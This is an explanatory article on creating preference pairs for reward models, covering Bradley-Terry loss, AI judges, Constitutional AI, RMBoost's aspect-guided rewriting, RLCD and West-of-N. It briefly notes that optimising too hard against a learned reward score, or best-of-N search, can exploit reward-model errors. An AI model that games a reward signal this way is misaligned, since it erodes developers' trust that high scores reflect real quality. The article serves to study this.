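# Aspect-guided rewriting of responses as a source of preference data

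## Preference pairs, reward models and where the labels come from

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Developers of language models collect thousands of these pairs and use them to train a reward model, which scores the quality of a response. The scores then guide further training of the language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are useful because people can often compare two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.

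Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another gave the name Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. It had the right name, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities influenced the choice.

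Aspect-guided rewriting is one way to make preference pairs with more control. A language model receives an existing response, a guideline, a list of aspects (named dimensions of quality, such as honesty or completeness) with their definitions, and an instruction to write a better or worse version. The original and the new version form the pair, and the instruction determines which one is labeled as preferred. Whether this is a good idea depends on how a reward model uses the pair and how other ways of getting labels fail.

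### How a reward model learns from a pair

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then need a rule that connects two numbers to one preference. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that A is the better one is

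$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The training loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the chosen response being preferred. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. With equal scores the loss would be 0.69, and with a difference of 3.0 it would be about 0.05. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so it pushes chosen scores up relative to rejected ones, and pushes less when the chosen score is already well above the rejected one.

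Now suppose the wrong response in the same pair was marked as preferred. The model gives the labelled response a probability of only 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the labelled response, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the wrong one. At this score gap, the gradient from a mislabelled pair is almost three times as large as that from a correctly labelled pair. Such errors are called label noise, and much of the work on constructing preference pairs tries to reduce them.

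The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and scores for responses to different prompts need not be comparable. The formula also doesn't include the reason one response was preferred, so a reward model trained on the PRISM pair could lower its loss by favouring either the correct name or length.

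### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this method to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for responses somewhat like those it has seen. Drift remains a problem despite this penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that optimising too hard against a learned score eventually worsens performance on the true objective.

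The second use, best-of-N selection, needs no further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes how a larger N raises the expected score but requires more generation. But a higher score doesn't always mean a better response, because the reward model makes mistakes, and a larger N makes it easier to find a response that exploits them.

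*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each response's score with a measure of how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from.

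Researchers often use *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) to test whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, verified by people. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the result is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen one scores higher. Guessing yields 50%. The main sections cover ordinary chat, "chat hard" (trick questions and subtly different instructions), safety and reasoning; older preference test sets count at half weight. Some rejected responses in the hard section read well but answer a different prompt, while the code items pair a correct program with a buggy one. The top open model in 2024 got 96.9% on chat and 76.8% on chat hard.

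This kind of accuracy bears more directly on best-of-N than on reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet the same perfect model can do worse than a less accurate one as the target of reinforcement learning. A gain on RewardBench is thus evidence of better ranking, and only indirect evidence of a better language model at the end. (The same holds, to a lesser degree, for newer tests such as the one by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, where models score about 20 points lower.)

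### Labels from people

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after screening them with a test. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model's dataset of about 33,000 prompts produced several times as many pairs.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which puts a rough limit on the accuracy to expect from a reward model trained on such labels. The reward models came close, predicting the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Not all of the disagreement is error, since two careful people may weigh brevity against completeness differently, and a single label per pair cannot record that difference. Some datasets try to capture the reasons as well. HelpSteer3, which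 *RightDiff* (2026) uses as part of its training data, includes explanations that professional annotators wrote for each pair, although this adds to the expense of data that is already expensive to collect.

### Labels from an AI judge

An AI judge, a language model asked which of two responses is better, can replace human labellers without any other change to the procedure. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) starts from 155,577 human-labelled pairs from the public comparison site Arena, then makes a second dataset with the same prompts and responses but a judge's labels. The usual reason for using a judge is cost. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model as the annotator to compare many ways of choosing pairs at scale, and states that it does not aim to replace human judgment entirely.

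*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled by human experts, the judges matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of cases, excluding ties. On RewardBench the range was 83% to 96%. The range was widest on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness, from about 65% to 96%. Raw agreement overstates how good a judge is, because two raters will agree on some items by chance. After correction for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best judge on MT-Bench scored only 0.51.

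Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, clearly favoured responses based on their position, and did so consistently enough that repeating the question would not have exposed the bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias. A preference for longer answers, a well-known fault of earlier judges, had nearly vanished in all 21. In training data, position bias acts like ordinary noise if the order of the responses is random, but a judge's preference for some style will carry over to the reward model.

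Preference pairs most commonly come from best-of-N sampling, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). Developers sample N responses from one model and have a person, a reward model or a judge pick the best. The best becomes the chosen response, and the rejected one is either the worst of the batch or a random one from the rest. A larger N widens the gap in quality within each pair, but it also concentrates the winners near the top, so the reward model is trained on fewer comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the bottleneck.

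### Pairs with a label built in

Two samples from the same model are often about equally good, which gives the judge little basis for choosing between them. In an example from *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a user wants help making a nasty claim about someone. Both ordinary samples helped the user, and the judge still preferred one of them, with a probability of 0.58. *RLCD* instead generates the two responses from different prompts, one asking for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one, and labels the response to the harmless prompt as better without using a judge. In the example, the harmless prompt produced a warning about the consequences, and the harmful prompt produced cheerful encouragement.

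Yang and colleagues then trained assistants on both kinds of data and had people compare them. When a model with 7 billion parameters produced the data, people rated the assistant trained on contrasting prompts much more helpful, at 5.88 on average against 3.12 for the one trained on judged pairs. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the ratings were nearly equal, at 4.51 against 4.49. The gap in harmlessness also narrowed, from 5.62 against 3.38 to 4.71 against 4.29. A larger model is presumably a better judge, so the benefit of a built-in label seems to depend a good deal on how bad the available judge is. Both models are much weaker than the judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

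Developers can also decide in advance which response to prefer by pairing a response from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and assuming that the stronger model did better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), pairs whose chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model improved an 8-billion-parameter model as much as the Tülu 3 preference data did, although strong models had supplied the chosen responses in that dataset. The improvement depended on the difference in quality within each pair. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies the idea in training an open model, pairing responses with deliberately worse ones for DPO. This is encouraging for rewriting because the better response in a pair does not have to be excellent, provided that the other one is reliably worse.

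Edits to code can be even more precise. One dataset in the training mix of *RightDiff* was built by adding bugs to working programs. Its makers also deleted giveaways, such as comments mentioning the error, so that a reward model could not identify the broken version by its style.

Rewriting changes the quality of prose roughly as the bugs change the quality of code. A conditioned rewrite is an upgrade if the instruction calls for something better than the original, and a degradation if it calls for something worse. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model raise or lower one attribute of an answer, such as its factuality, while changing the rest as little as possible. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) builds a synthetic training set of 11,346 pairs by improving weak replies to pupils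 aspect by aspect and making good ones worse. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, choose the label first and then ask for a second response to fit it. In prose, however, no compiler or test suite can confirm that the edit followed the instruction.

### Constitutional AI, an ancestor

Language models were revising responses under written principles before anyone used the revisions in preference pairs. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Their method had two stages that are easy to confuse.

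The first stage began with a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, about 42,500 of them written by people, then told it to criticise its own answer and rewrite it in response. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, noted in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and advised against it in its revision. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then used supervised training to teach a pretrained model to reproduce the revisions, along with samples of helpful answers. They did not use the harmful originals as rejected responses.

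Only the second stage used preference labels. The newly trained model wrote two new responses to each prompt, and another language model read both along with a principle and chose between them as options A and B. The label was the probability it gave each letter, so a close case could be labelled 60-40 instead of 100-0. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. They combined the 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. Too much of this training made the assistant harsh or prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

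Constitutional AI therefore includes both rewriting under principles and preference pairs, but the pairs are ordinary sampled responses compared by a judge. Rewrite-based preference data combines the two by pairing each revision with its original. Bai and colleagues scored the successive revisions from the first stage with reward models trained on human labels, and the average harmlessness score rose with every round while the average helpfulness score fell. These results suggest that a label preferring the revision would usually have been correct for harmlessness but often wrong for helpfulness.

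## How a response is rewritten under a list of aspects

RMBoost pairs each rewritten response with its original, unlike Constitutional AI. Shen and colleagues developed the method at Google and Emory University and applied it to answering questions from Wikipedia passages (the QA Feedback dataset), following general instructions (Ultra Feedback) and summarising Reddit posts (TLDR).

### The steps of RMBoost

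The procedure starts from a set of prompts that have no responses or labels. For each prompt:

1. A language model writes a first response.
2. The program sets the label of the second response, either "more preferred" or "less preferred", before that response exists.
3. The program gives the model the prompt, the first response and the guideline, with an instruction that matches the label.
4. The model selects a few aspects from the guideline and writes a second response that is better or worse than the first on those aspects.
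5. The program stores the two responses as a pair. If the label was "less preferred", the first response is the chosen one. If it was "more preferred", the second one is.

An AI judge can then check the finished pair, though this step is optional. In the main experiments, Google's PaLM 2-L wrote both responses. Shen and colleagues later repeated the work with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their example, the model receives a short summary of a Reddit post and writes another with worse coverage and accuracy.

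The argument for rewriting is that AI judges make many of their mistakes when they have to weigh several aspects at once, while language models are good at changing a text in a stated direction. Suppose one answer is accurate but leaves something out, and another is complete but has a wrong date. A judge has to decide which fault matters more. A rewriting model doesn't have to make that choice, because all its changes go in the same direction. The argument assumes that the rewrite leaves the other aspects alone. If the model makes an answer less complete but also makes it clearer, someone would again have to weigh completeness against clarity.

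### What the prompt contains

Shen and colleagues print their prompts in full. The prompt for degrading an answer in QA Feedback first gives the model the role of a professor at a top university who teaches students to answer complex questions from Wikipedia passages. For Ultra Feedback, the role is a researcher training a language model. The prompt then states the task, which is to write a response worse than a given good response "for some aspects". A longer task description splits this into two steps, first selecting a few aspects and then writing a response that is worse on them.

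The guideline comes next and makes up most of the instructions. After a general account of a good answer, it defines three aspects:

- *Relevance and coherence* concerns irrelevant information, major grammatical errors and statements that contradict common sense.
- *Factuality and faithfulness* requires the response to agree with the passages and to contain facts that a reader could verify. Common sense, such as a bicycle having two wheels, needs no verification.
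- *Completeness* requires every answer to the question, plus "crucial auxiliary information".

Because "crucial auxiliary information" is a broad phrase, the guideline defines it as supporting information that a human-written reference answer uses. A good response needs this information only if the passages also contain it. The TLDR guideline lists coherence, accuracy and coverage as its aspects, and the Ultra Feedback guideline lists five, including honesty and helpfulness.

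The question, the passages, the reference answer and the good response follow the guideline, each between its own tags. The prompt ends with instructions for the model to read everything, think the task through step by step and put the new response between a final pair of tags, so that a program can extract it.

This wording doesn't require the model to keep the rest of the response the same, so a completely new answer would satisfy the instruction as well as a change to one word. The model also doesn't have to report which aspects it selected. The finished pair therefore records which response should be better but not in what respect, and a developer couldn't easily pick out only the pairs about completeness. The wording is also slightly inconsistent, because the task description calls for a response that is worse on a few aspects while the closing line calls for a "bad response", which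 could lead a model to make everything worse.

The prompt for the first response contains the same guideline and, for QA Feedback, the same reference answer, so this response is not quite an ordinary sample either. In QA Feedback, the model must write a good first response of roughly the reference's length without copying it, while the prompt for the second response has no length instruction. Most users of the method would not be able to provide a reference answer, and the Ultra Feedback and TLDR prompts don't include one.

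Shen and colleagues print only the prompts for degrading a response. They write that for upgrades, one can switch the order of the two prompts and change a few words. Taken literally, this means that the model first writes a poor response on purpose and then improves it. Upgrading and degrading then both produce one deliberately good response and one deliberately bad one, in opposite orders, so this kind of upgrade is rather different from improving an answer that a model had tried to get right.

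The definitions seem to matter, because replacing them with general words such as "good" and "bad" made the resulting reward model less accurate on all three datasets. Someone has to write them, though, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that RMBoost assumes the prompt's author knows all the relevant criteria. If the author forgets to list a quality, the model isn't prompted to vary it.

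### An example: the Suez Canal

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and how long it took to build. The model responds, "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after about ten years of construction." Both facts are correct. Here are three conditioned rewrites of this response.

| Rewrite | New version | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation in accuracy | The Suez Canal opened in November 1879, after about ten years of construction. | Original |
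| Degradation in completeness | The Suez Canal opened in November 1869. | Original |
| Upgrade in helpfulness | The Suez Canal opened on 17 November 1869. Construction had begun in April 1859, so it took about ten and a half years. | New version |

The accuracy edit changes one digit of the year. Under the QA Feedback guideline, this is a factuality failure because the year would no longer match the passages. The completeness edit removes half of the answer, but the rest is still true. The upgrade adds the exact day and the start date, so the reader can check the duration.

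The original is preferred in two of these pairs and rejected in the third. To fit all three pairs, a reward model has to score the upgrade above the original and the original above both degradations. The pairs don't determine which degradation is worse.

The rewrites also change the response's length, although no instruction mentioned it. The original has 13 words, the incomplete version 7 and the upgrade 23. The longer response is preferred in both pairs where length differs, so a reward model could rank those pairs correctly by counting words. That would not work for the accuracy pair, where both responses are the same length.

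In RMBoost the model selects a few aspects at a time, so it could also combine the first two edits and write "The Suez Canal opened in November 1879", which is both wrong and incomplete. The label would be more reliable, because two faults are harder to miss than one. But a reward model could learn less about either fault from this pair, since detecting one would be enough to rank the responses correctly.

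### Two methods that do not edit

RLCD also fixes the label in advance, by using two opposed prompts, but neither response is an edit of the other. Yang and colleagues require the positive prompt to be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the two to be worded as similarly as possible otherwise. For harmlessness, they put a short description in parentheses just before the assistant's reply, so the prompts can differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". They wrote 16 pairs of these descriptions, modelled on the principles in Constitutional AI, and drew one pair at random each time. They used a single pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines, covering interest, form and relevance to the premise.

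Yang and colleagues suggest that keeping the wording of the prompts similar often deserves more attention than making the contrast between them strong. They found that the method amplifies even a small contrast, but any unrelated difference in wording can carry over into the responses.

Even so, two fresh samples will differ in ways that nobody chose. Asked for a helpful reply about the Suez Canal, a model might produce the original answer above. Asked for an unhelpful one, it might write that the canal opened a long time ago and the user should look it up. These responses differ in accuracy of detail, completeness, tone and length all at once. Two samples from identical prompts would differ in phrasing as well. An editor has the first response in front of it and can keep most of the text. The difference is easy to see in symbols. If $x$ is the prompt, RLCD draws its responses from

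$$y_+ \sim P(y \mid x, I_+), \qquad y_- \sim P(y \mid x, I_-)$$

where $I_+$ and $I_-$ are the positive and negative instructions. RMBoost draws them from

$$y_1 \sim P(y \mid x), \qquad y_2 \sim P(y \mid x, y_1, l, I)$$

where $l$ is the label and $I$ is the instruction containing the guideline. The second response depends on the first only in RMBoost. (Writing the first draw as $P(y \mid x)$ is a simplification, given how much the actual prompt for the first response contains.)

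An opposed pair of prompts doesn't guarantee a correct label. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the response to the positive prompt is sometimes the worse one, because a model may understand the instructions poorly and because sampling is random. The paper therefore uses the contrasting prompts again to have the model score the responses it has just written. A rewriting model can also fail to follow its instruction.

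Shen and colleagues say that RLCD typically varies a single aspect, and they present the use of several aspects as an advantage of their own method. Yet the RLCD prompts they wrote for their comparison contain the whole guideline, with every aspect described positively in one prompt and negatively in the other. A bad response in that version has at least one of the listed faults. The two prompts also differ by far more than a word or two, contrary to the rule that their wording be similar. The comparison therefore mostly tests editing against fresh sampling, and is weaker evidence about the number of aspects or about RLCD as Yang and colleagues designed it.

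Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, avoid instructions to write well or badly altogether. They sample 64 responses to each prompt from the model that they intend to train, and keep the best and the worst. (The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".) A preference model, trained beforehand on human comparisons, does the choosing. If $P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $i$ being better than response $j$, the pair is

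$$(y_+, y_-) = \underset{y_i,\, y_j}{\arg\max}\; P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$$

In practice, a tournament finds the two extremes. The training data then combines equal numbers of new and human pairs. An optional filter removes pairs on which the preference model has low confidence and responses the sampled model would rarely produce.

Taking the extremes helps because the preference model is less likely to confuse a very good response with a very bad one than to misjudge two middling ones. Pace and colleagues show that if the preference model's probability is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the chance of a correct label approaches a value of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as N grows. For an error of at most 0.05, that value is at least 90%. The condition is hard to meet, though, because it must hold for every pair, and a search through many responses tends to turn up the ones that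 the preference model misjudges most.

Adding these pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to about 2.3%. For comparison, Pace and colleagues cite earlier work on summarisation in which doubling the human data raised accuracy by about 1%. The gain was larger when the original preference model was better, so West-of-N needs a fairly good one to begin with. Pace and colleagues trained theirs on half of the human comparisons in each dataset, whereas RMBoost can start without any preference labels.

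The two methods also differ in which faults they can produce. If a competent model answered a question about the Suez Canal sixty-four times, nearly all the answers would probably give the right year and duration. The best and worst answers might then differ in phrasing or added detail, and a reward model would learn nothing from the pair about wrong dates. An editor can insert a wrong date on request, but that error may not resemble the ones the model makes unprompted. West-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only responses the model gives on its own.

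### What the rewriting costs

RMBoost and RLCD both call the language model twice for each pair. Shen and colleagues found that RMBoost used about 30% more tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) than RLCD, because its second prompt includes the first response and its outputs are longer. Starting from an existing response removes one of the two calls. Shen and colleagues tested this by treating responses from supervised training datasets as the preferred ones and generating only the degraded versions.

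At OpenAI's bulk prices from around April 2024, the QA Feedback set cost $41 with GPT-4 and less than $2 with GPT-3.5. The TLDR set cost about $149 with GPT-4 and about $6 with GPT-3.5. PaLM 2-L would have cost about as much as GPT-4. Shen and colleagues expect this to be cheaper than expert annotation in general, but they do not give a price for the annotation.

West-of-N needs 64 responses where RMBoost needs two, and finding the best of 64 through pairwise comparisons takes at least 63 comparisons. But the responses come from the model being trained, which had 2 or 11 billion parameters in these experiments, so each one takes little compute to generate. RMBoost depends on a model that can follow a long instruction, and the data from GPT-4 produced better reward models than the data from GPT-3.5.

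### Several aspects, one aspect or a written critique

RMBoost asks a model to choose a few aspects from the list and make the response worse on them. The same prompt serves for a whole dataset and can yield many kinds of fault, a variety that Shen and colleagues value. But they do not report how often the model picked each aspect. If dropping a sentence is the easiest way to make an answer worse, a model may do so most of the time, whatever the guideline contains.

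A developer can name a single aspect instead, as Srivastava and colleagues do. The developer then knows the intended reason for each label and can decide how many pairs to make for accuracy and how many for completeness. However, every aspect needs a separate request, and each pair covers only one aspect. Naming the aspect also doesn't determine the exact edit. An editor asked to make a response "less accurate" could give the wrong year for the Suez Canal or place it on the wrong continent.

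The strictest instruction for a rewrite is to make only the changes that a written critique calls for. Two groups used this approach in 2026 in work on generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, show that these models often choose correctly for poor reasons. On pairs from HelpSteer3, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and about 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their own models to match critiques written by people as well as to make the right choice.

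They then used editing to test whether the critiques had become more useful. A 7-billion-parameter model responded to mathematics and programming questions and to difficult open-ended requests. The new reward model selected the two best responses to each, and a reward model wrote a critique of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the question, both responses and the critique, with an instruction headed "edit-only mode". Under this instruction, the editor may not answer the question. If the critique identifies a factual or mathematical error, the editor may replace that one piece of information. It may not correct other errors, improve the style or add anything unless the critique explicitly calls for it, and it must check its changes against the critique before responding.

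Wang and colleagues scored the edited responses as final answers. With critiques from a reward model trained only to make the right choice, 67.0% of the mathematics answers and 82.3% of the programs were correct. With critiques from the model trained on human critiques, the figures were 68.4% and 87.2%. The editor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was restricted because it is far stronger than the model that wrote the responses, and the scores would measure its own ability if it could simply solve the problems. Its ability can still affect the scores, because a critique may point to a wrong result without giving the right one, which the editor then has to supply. But the editor was the same in both conditions, so its help does not obviously favour either reward model.

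Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reuse the instruction for the same purpose. They add that the editor must return one complete response, and that it should return the preferred response unchanged if the critique calls for no change. The editors were Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B. For every question, each editor wrote eight candidates of its own, and a reward model picked two and critiqued them for that editor to revise. Across 1,164 questions, critiques from the reward model that Li and colleagues trained led to larger improvements over a direct answer than those from three other reward models. However, each reward model chose its own two candidates, so part of the improvement may come from better selection rather than better critiques.

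Both studies use the edited response to test the critique. Neither pairs it with an original or trains a reward model on such pairs, so whether critique-bound editing makes good preference data is an open question. One advantage is that each pair would come with a written reason for its label, which RMBoost's pairs lack. For the version of the Suez answer that gives only the opening date, the critique might be that it omits the length of construction. An editor following the rules would then add "after about ten years of construction" and change nothing else. But the label would depend entirely on the critique being right. If the critique wrongly gave the opening year as 1879, the editor would insert the error, and the worse response would be labeled as the better one.

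## Fixing the label before the rewrite: less label noise, more distribution shift

The argument for RMBoost is that AI judges struggle to weigh several aspects at once and that language models edit reliably in a stated direction. If both claims are true, a pair written to match a preset label should have a more reliable label than a pair that a judge labels afterwards.

The drawback is that the second response comes from an editing prompt, so it may differ from the responses that the reward model will later score. Shen and colleagues expect their method to help when this distribution shift is small compared with the reduction in label noise.

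### Weighing several aspects at once

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the claim about judges than Shen and colleagues, who don't test it directly. In that study, 21 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and specificity. Two judges agreed on the overall winner 74.0% of the time, but on a single attribute 88.2% of the time. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout answers was better. All 19 judged the second answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent verdict on insight judged the first more insightful, so they differed over which quality mattered more.

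Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, since judges can share a mistake. But Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's attribute verdicts fixed and learned new weights for combining them from reference labels. Average agreement with the reference labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, so some of the errors came from how the judges weighed the attributes. More than a quarter of the overall verdicts still disagreed with the reference labels. Judges also disagree about some of the attributes themselves. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

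One remedy is to give the judge a single criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by default to avoid halo effects, in which an impression of one quality affects the ratings of the others. Shen and colleagues' comparison judge is instead given the whole guideline, and it rates every aspect and picks an overall winner in one response. Asking about each aspect separately might have produced a stronger baseline for RMBoost.

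The workout example also shows that some pairs have no single true label, because different people would choose different answers. In the calculations below, the true label is therefore the probability that a person would choose a given answer.

### Following an editing instruction

Models make some kinds of edits more reliably than others. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) used a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to edit material from reading-comprehension tests, and one of the researchers checked the results. Paraphrases and removals of a negation were mostly valid. Edits that changed what a negation applied to, or the timing of events, were only moderately reliable, and "compositional" edits often failed. Newer models probably do better, but making an answer subtly less accurate may still be harder than shortening it.

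An edit can follow the instruction and still change something else. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), Llama 3 8B edited texts to make them more "humorous", and the evaluator judged the edited version more "offensive" than a control in 99% of cases. This example comes from a list of suspected failures, so the rate is not typical. Still, if a guideline asks for an engaging tone, an upgrade could make a response worse in a way the label doesn't reflect.

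### The same pairs with two kinds of label

Yang and colleagues generated pairs of responses from contrasting prompts, then trained one assistant on the built-in labels and another on a model's judgments of the same pairs. GPT-4 then compared the two assistants.

When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and judged them, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on built-in labels to the one trained on judged labels in 86.3% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts. With a 30-billion-parameter model, that figure fell to 47.3%. For story outlines it fell from 88.8% to 36.4%, so judged labels were clearly better for outlines with the larger model. The small model was much better at writing two contrasting responses than at judging which was better, but the larger model largely lacked this weakness. These pairs contain no edits, so the result supports fixing labels in advance more than it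 supports rewriting.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLM 2-L, the model used in RMBoost's main experiments, as a judge. It matched human preferences on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, but on dialogue, even with the best prompts, it matched them on only 69.1% of pairs for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The summaries were easier to judge because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident. The 20% error rate in the example below is therefore realistic for this judge on summaries, but lower than its measured error rate on dialogue.

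### The re-weighting factor

Shen and colleagues put label noise and distribution shift into one number, the re-weighting factor β. They start from ideal data, in which a model samples two responses independently and a person labels them. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $l$ is the label, the probability of a complete example is

$$\Pr{}^*(x, y_1, y_2, l) = \Pr(x)\,\Pr(y_1 \mid x)\,\Pr(y_2 \mid x)\,\Pr{}^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

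The last term is the true label probability, the chance that a person would give this label to these two responses.

Synthetic data has a different distribution, $\Pr^{\text{syn}}$, so some examples occur too often and others too rarely. If $L$ is the reward model's loss on an example, its average on synthetic data equals a weighted average on ideal data:

$$E_{\text{syn}}[L] = E_{*}[\beta L], \qquad \beta = \frac{\Pr^{\text{syn}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{\Pr^{*}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

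If β is 1, an example has the influence it should have. If β is 4, training gives it four times as much.

An AI judge sees ordinary responses but sometimes records the wrong label. Let $\tilde{l}$ be the label it records, and $Q(\tilde{l} \mid l)$ the probability that it records $\tilde{l}$ when the true label is $l$. The terms for the prompt and the responses are the same in both distributions, so they cancel, leaving

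$$\beta_{\text{judge}} = \frac{\sum_{l} \Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)\, Q(\tilde{l} \mid l)}{\Pr^*(\tilde{l} \mid x, y_1, y_2)}$$

Suppose the judge is wrong 20% of the time and has recorded a label that only 5% of people would give. Either the person's label was the unusual one and the judge recorded it correctly (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04), or the person's label was the usual one and the judge got it wrong (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19). These add up to 0.23, and dividing by 0.05 gives a β of 4.6. For the opposite label, which 95% of people would give, β is 0.77/0.95, or 0.81.

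For a rewrite, the judge's error term disappears and the second response has a new distribution. With $I$ for the instruction containing the guideline,

$$\beta_{\text{rewrite}} = \frac{\Pr(l)}{\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)}$$

$\Pr(l)$ is the label prior, which is 0.5 if the program requests upgrades and degradations equally often. The fraction on the right is the density ratio. It compares the probability of the second response under the editing prompt with its probability as an ordinary answer, and so measures the distribution shift. (RLCD has two density ratios, because both of its responses come from special prompts.)

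Suppose the density ratio is 1.2. If the edit succeeded and 95% of people would agree with the label, β is 0.5 × 1.2/0.95, or 0.63. If the edit failed and only 5% would agree, β is 0.5 × 1.2/0.05, or 12.

| Example | True probability of the recorded label | β |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, right label | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Judge, wrong label | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Rewrite, successful edit | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite, failed edit | 0.05 | 12 |

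In this example, a failed edit distorts training more than a misjudged pair. The judge would mislabel such a pair only 23% of the time, whereas the program mislabels a failed edit every time. Rewriting can still distort training less overall if failed edits are rare enough.

The density ratio of 1.2 is an illustration, and real ratios may be far larger. An editor that copies most of a response gives the copied words a probability close to 1, while a model writing from scratch could choose other words. If each of 20 words is 1.5 times as likely under the editing prompt, the ratio is above 3,000. Deliberate errors also raise the ratio, since a competent model would almost never give 1879 as the year the Suez Canal opened unless someone asked for a mistake.

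Shen and colleagues estimated β for their RMBoost pairs and for RLCD pairs, and found that the median was closer to 1 for RMBoost. The RMBoost values also had a wider range, which they take as a sign of diversity. But by their derivation, a wider range means more pairs have too much or too little influence.

A β far from 1 isn't always harmful. Training too often on some pairs has little effect on a reward model that can rank every pair correctly. The shift matters more when the model can fit some pairs only by losing accuracy on others, or when the data lacks the kind of pair the model will have to rank in use. Yang and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly, saying that contrasting prompts give more accurate labels but fewer close calls, which are usually the most informative examples for a classifier. Lee and colleagues note that ordinary samples also go out of date during reinforcement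 learning.

### The term that does not cancel

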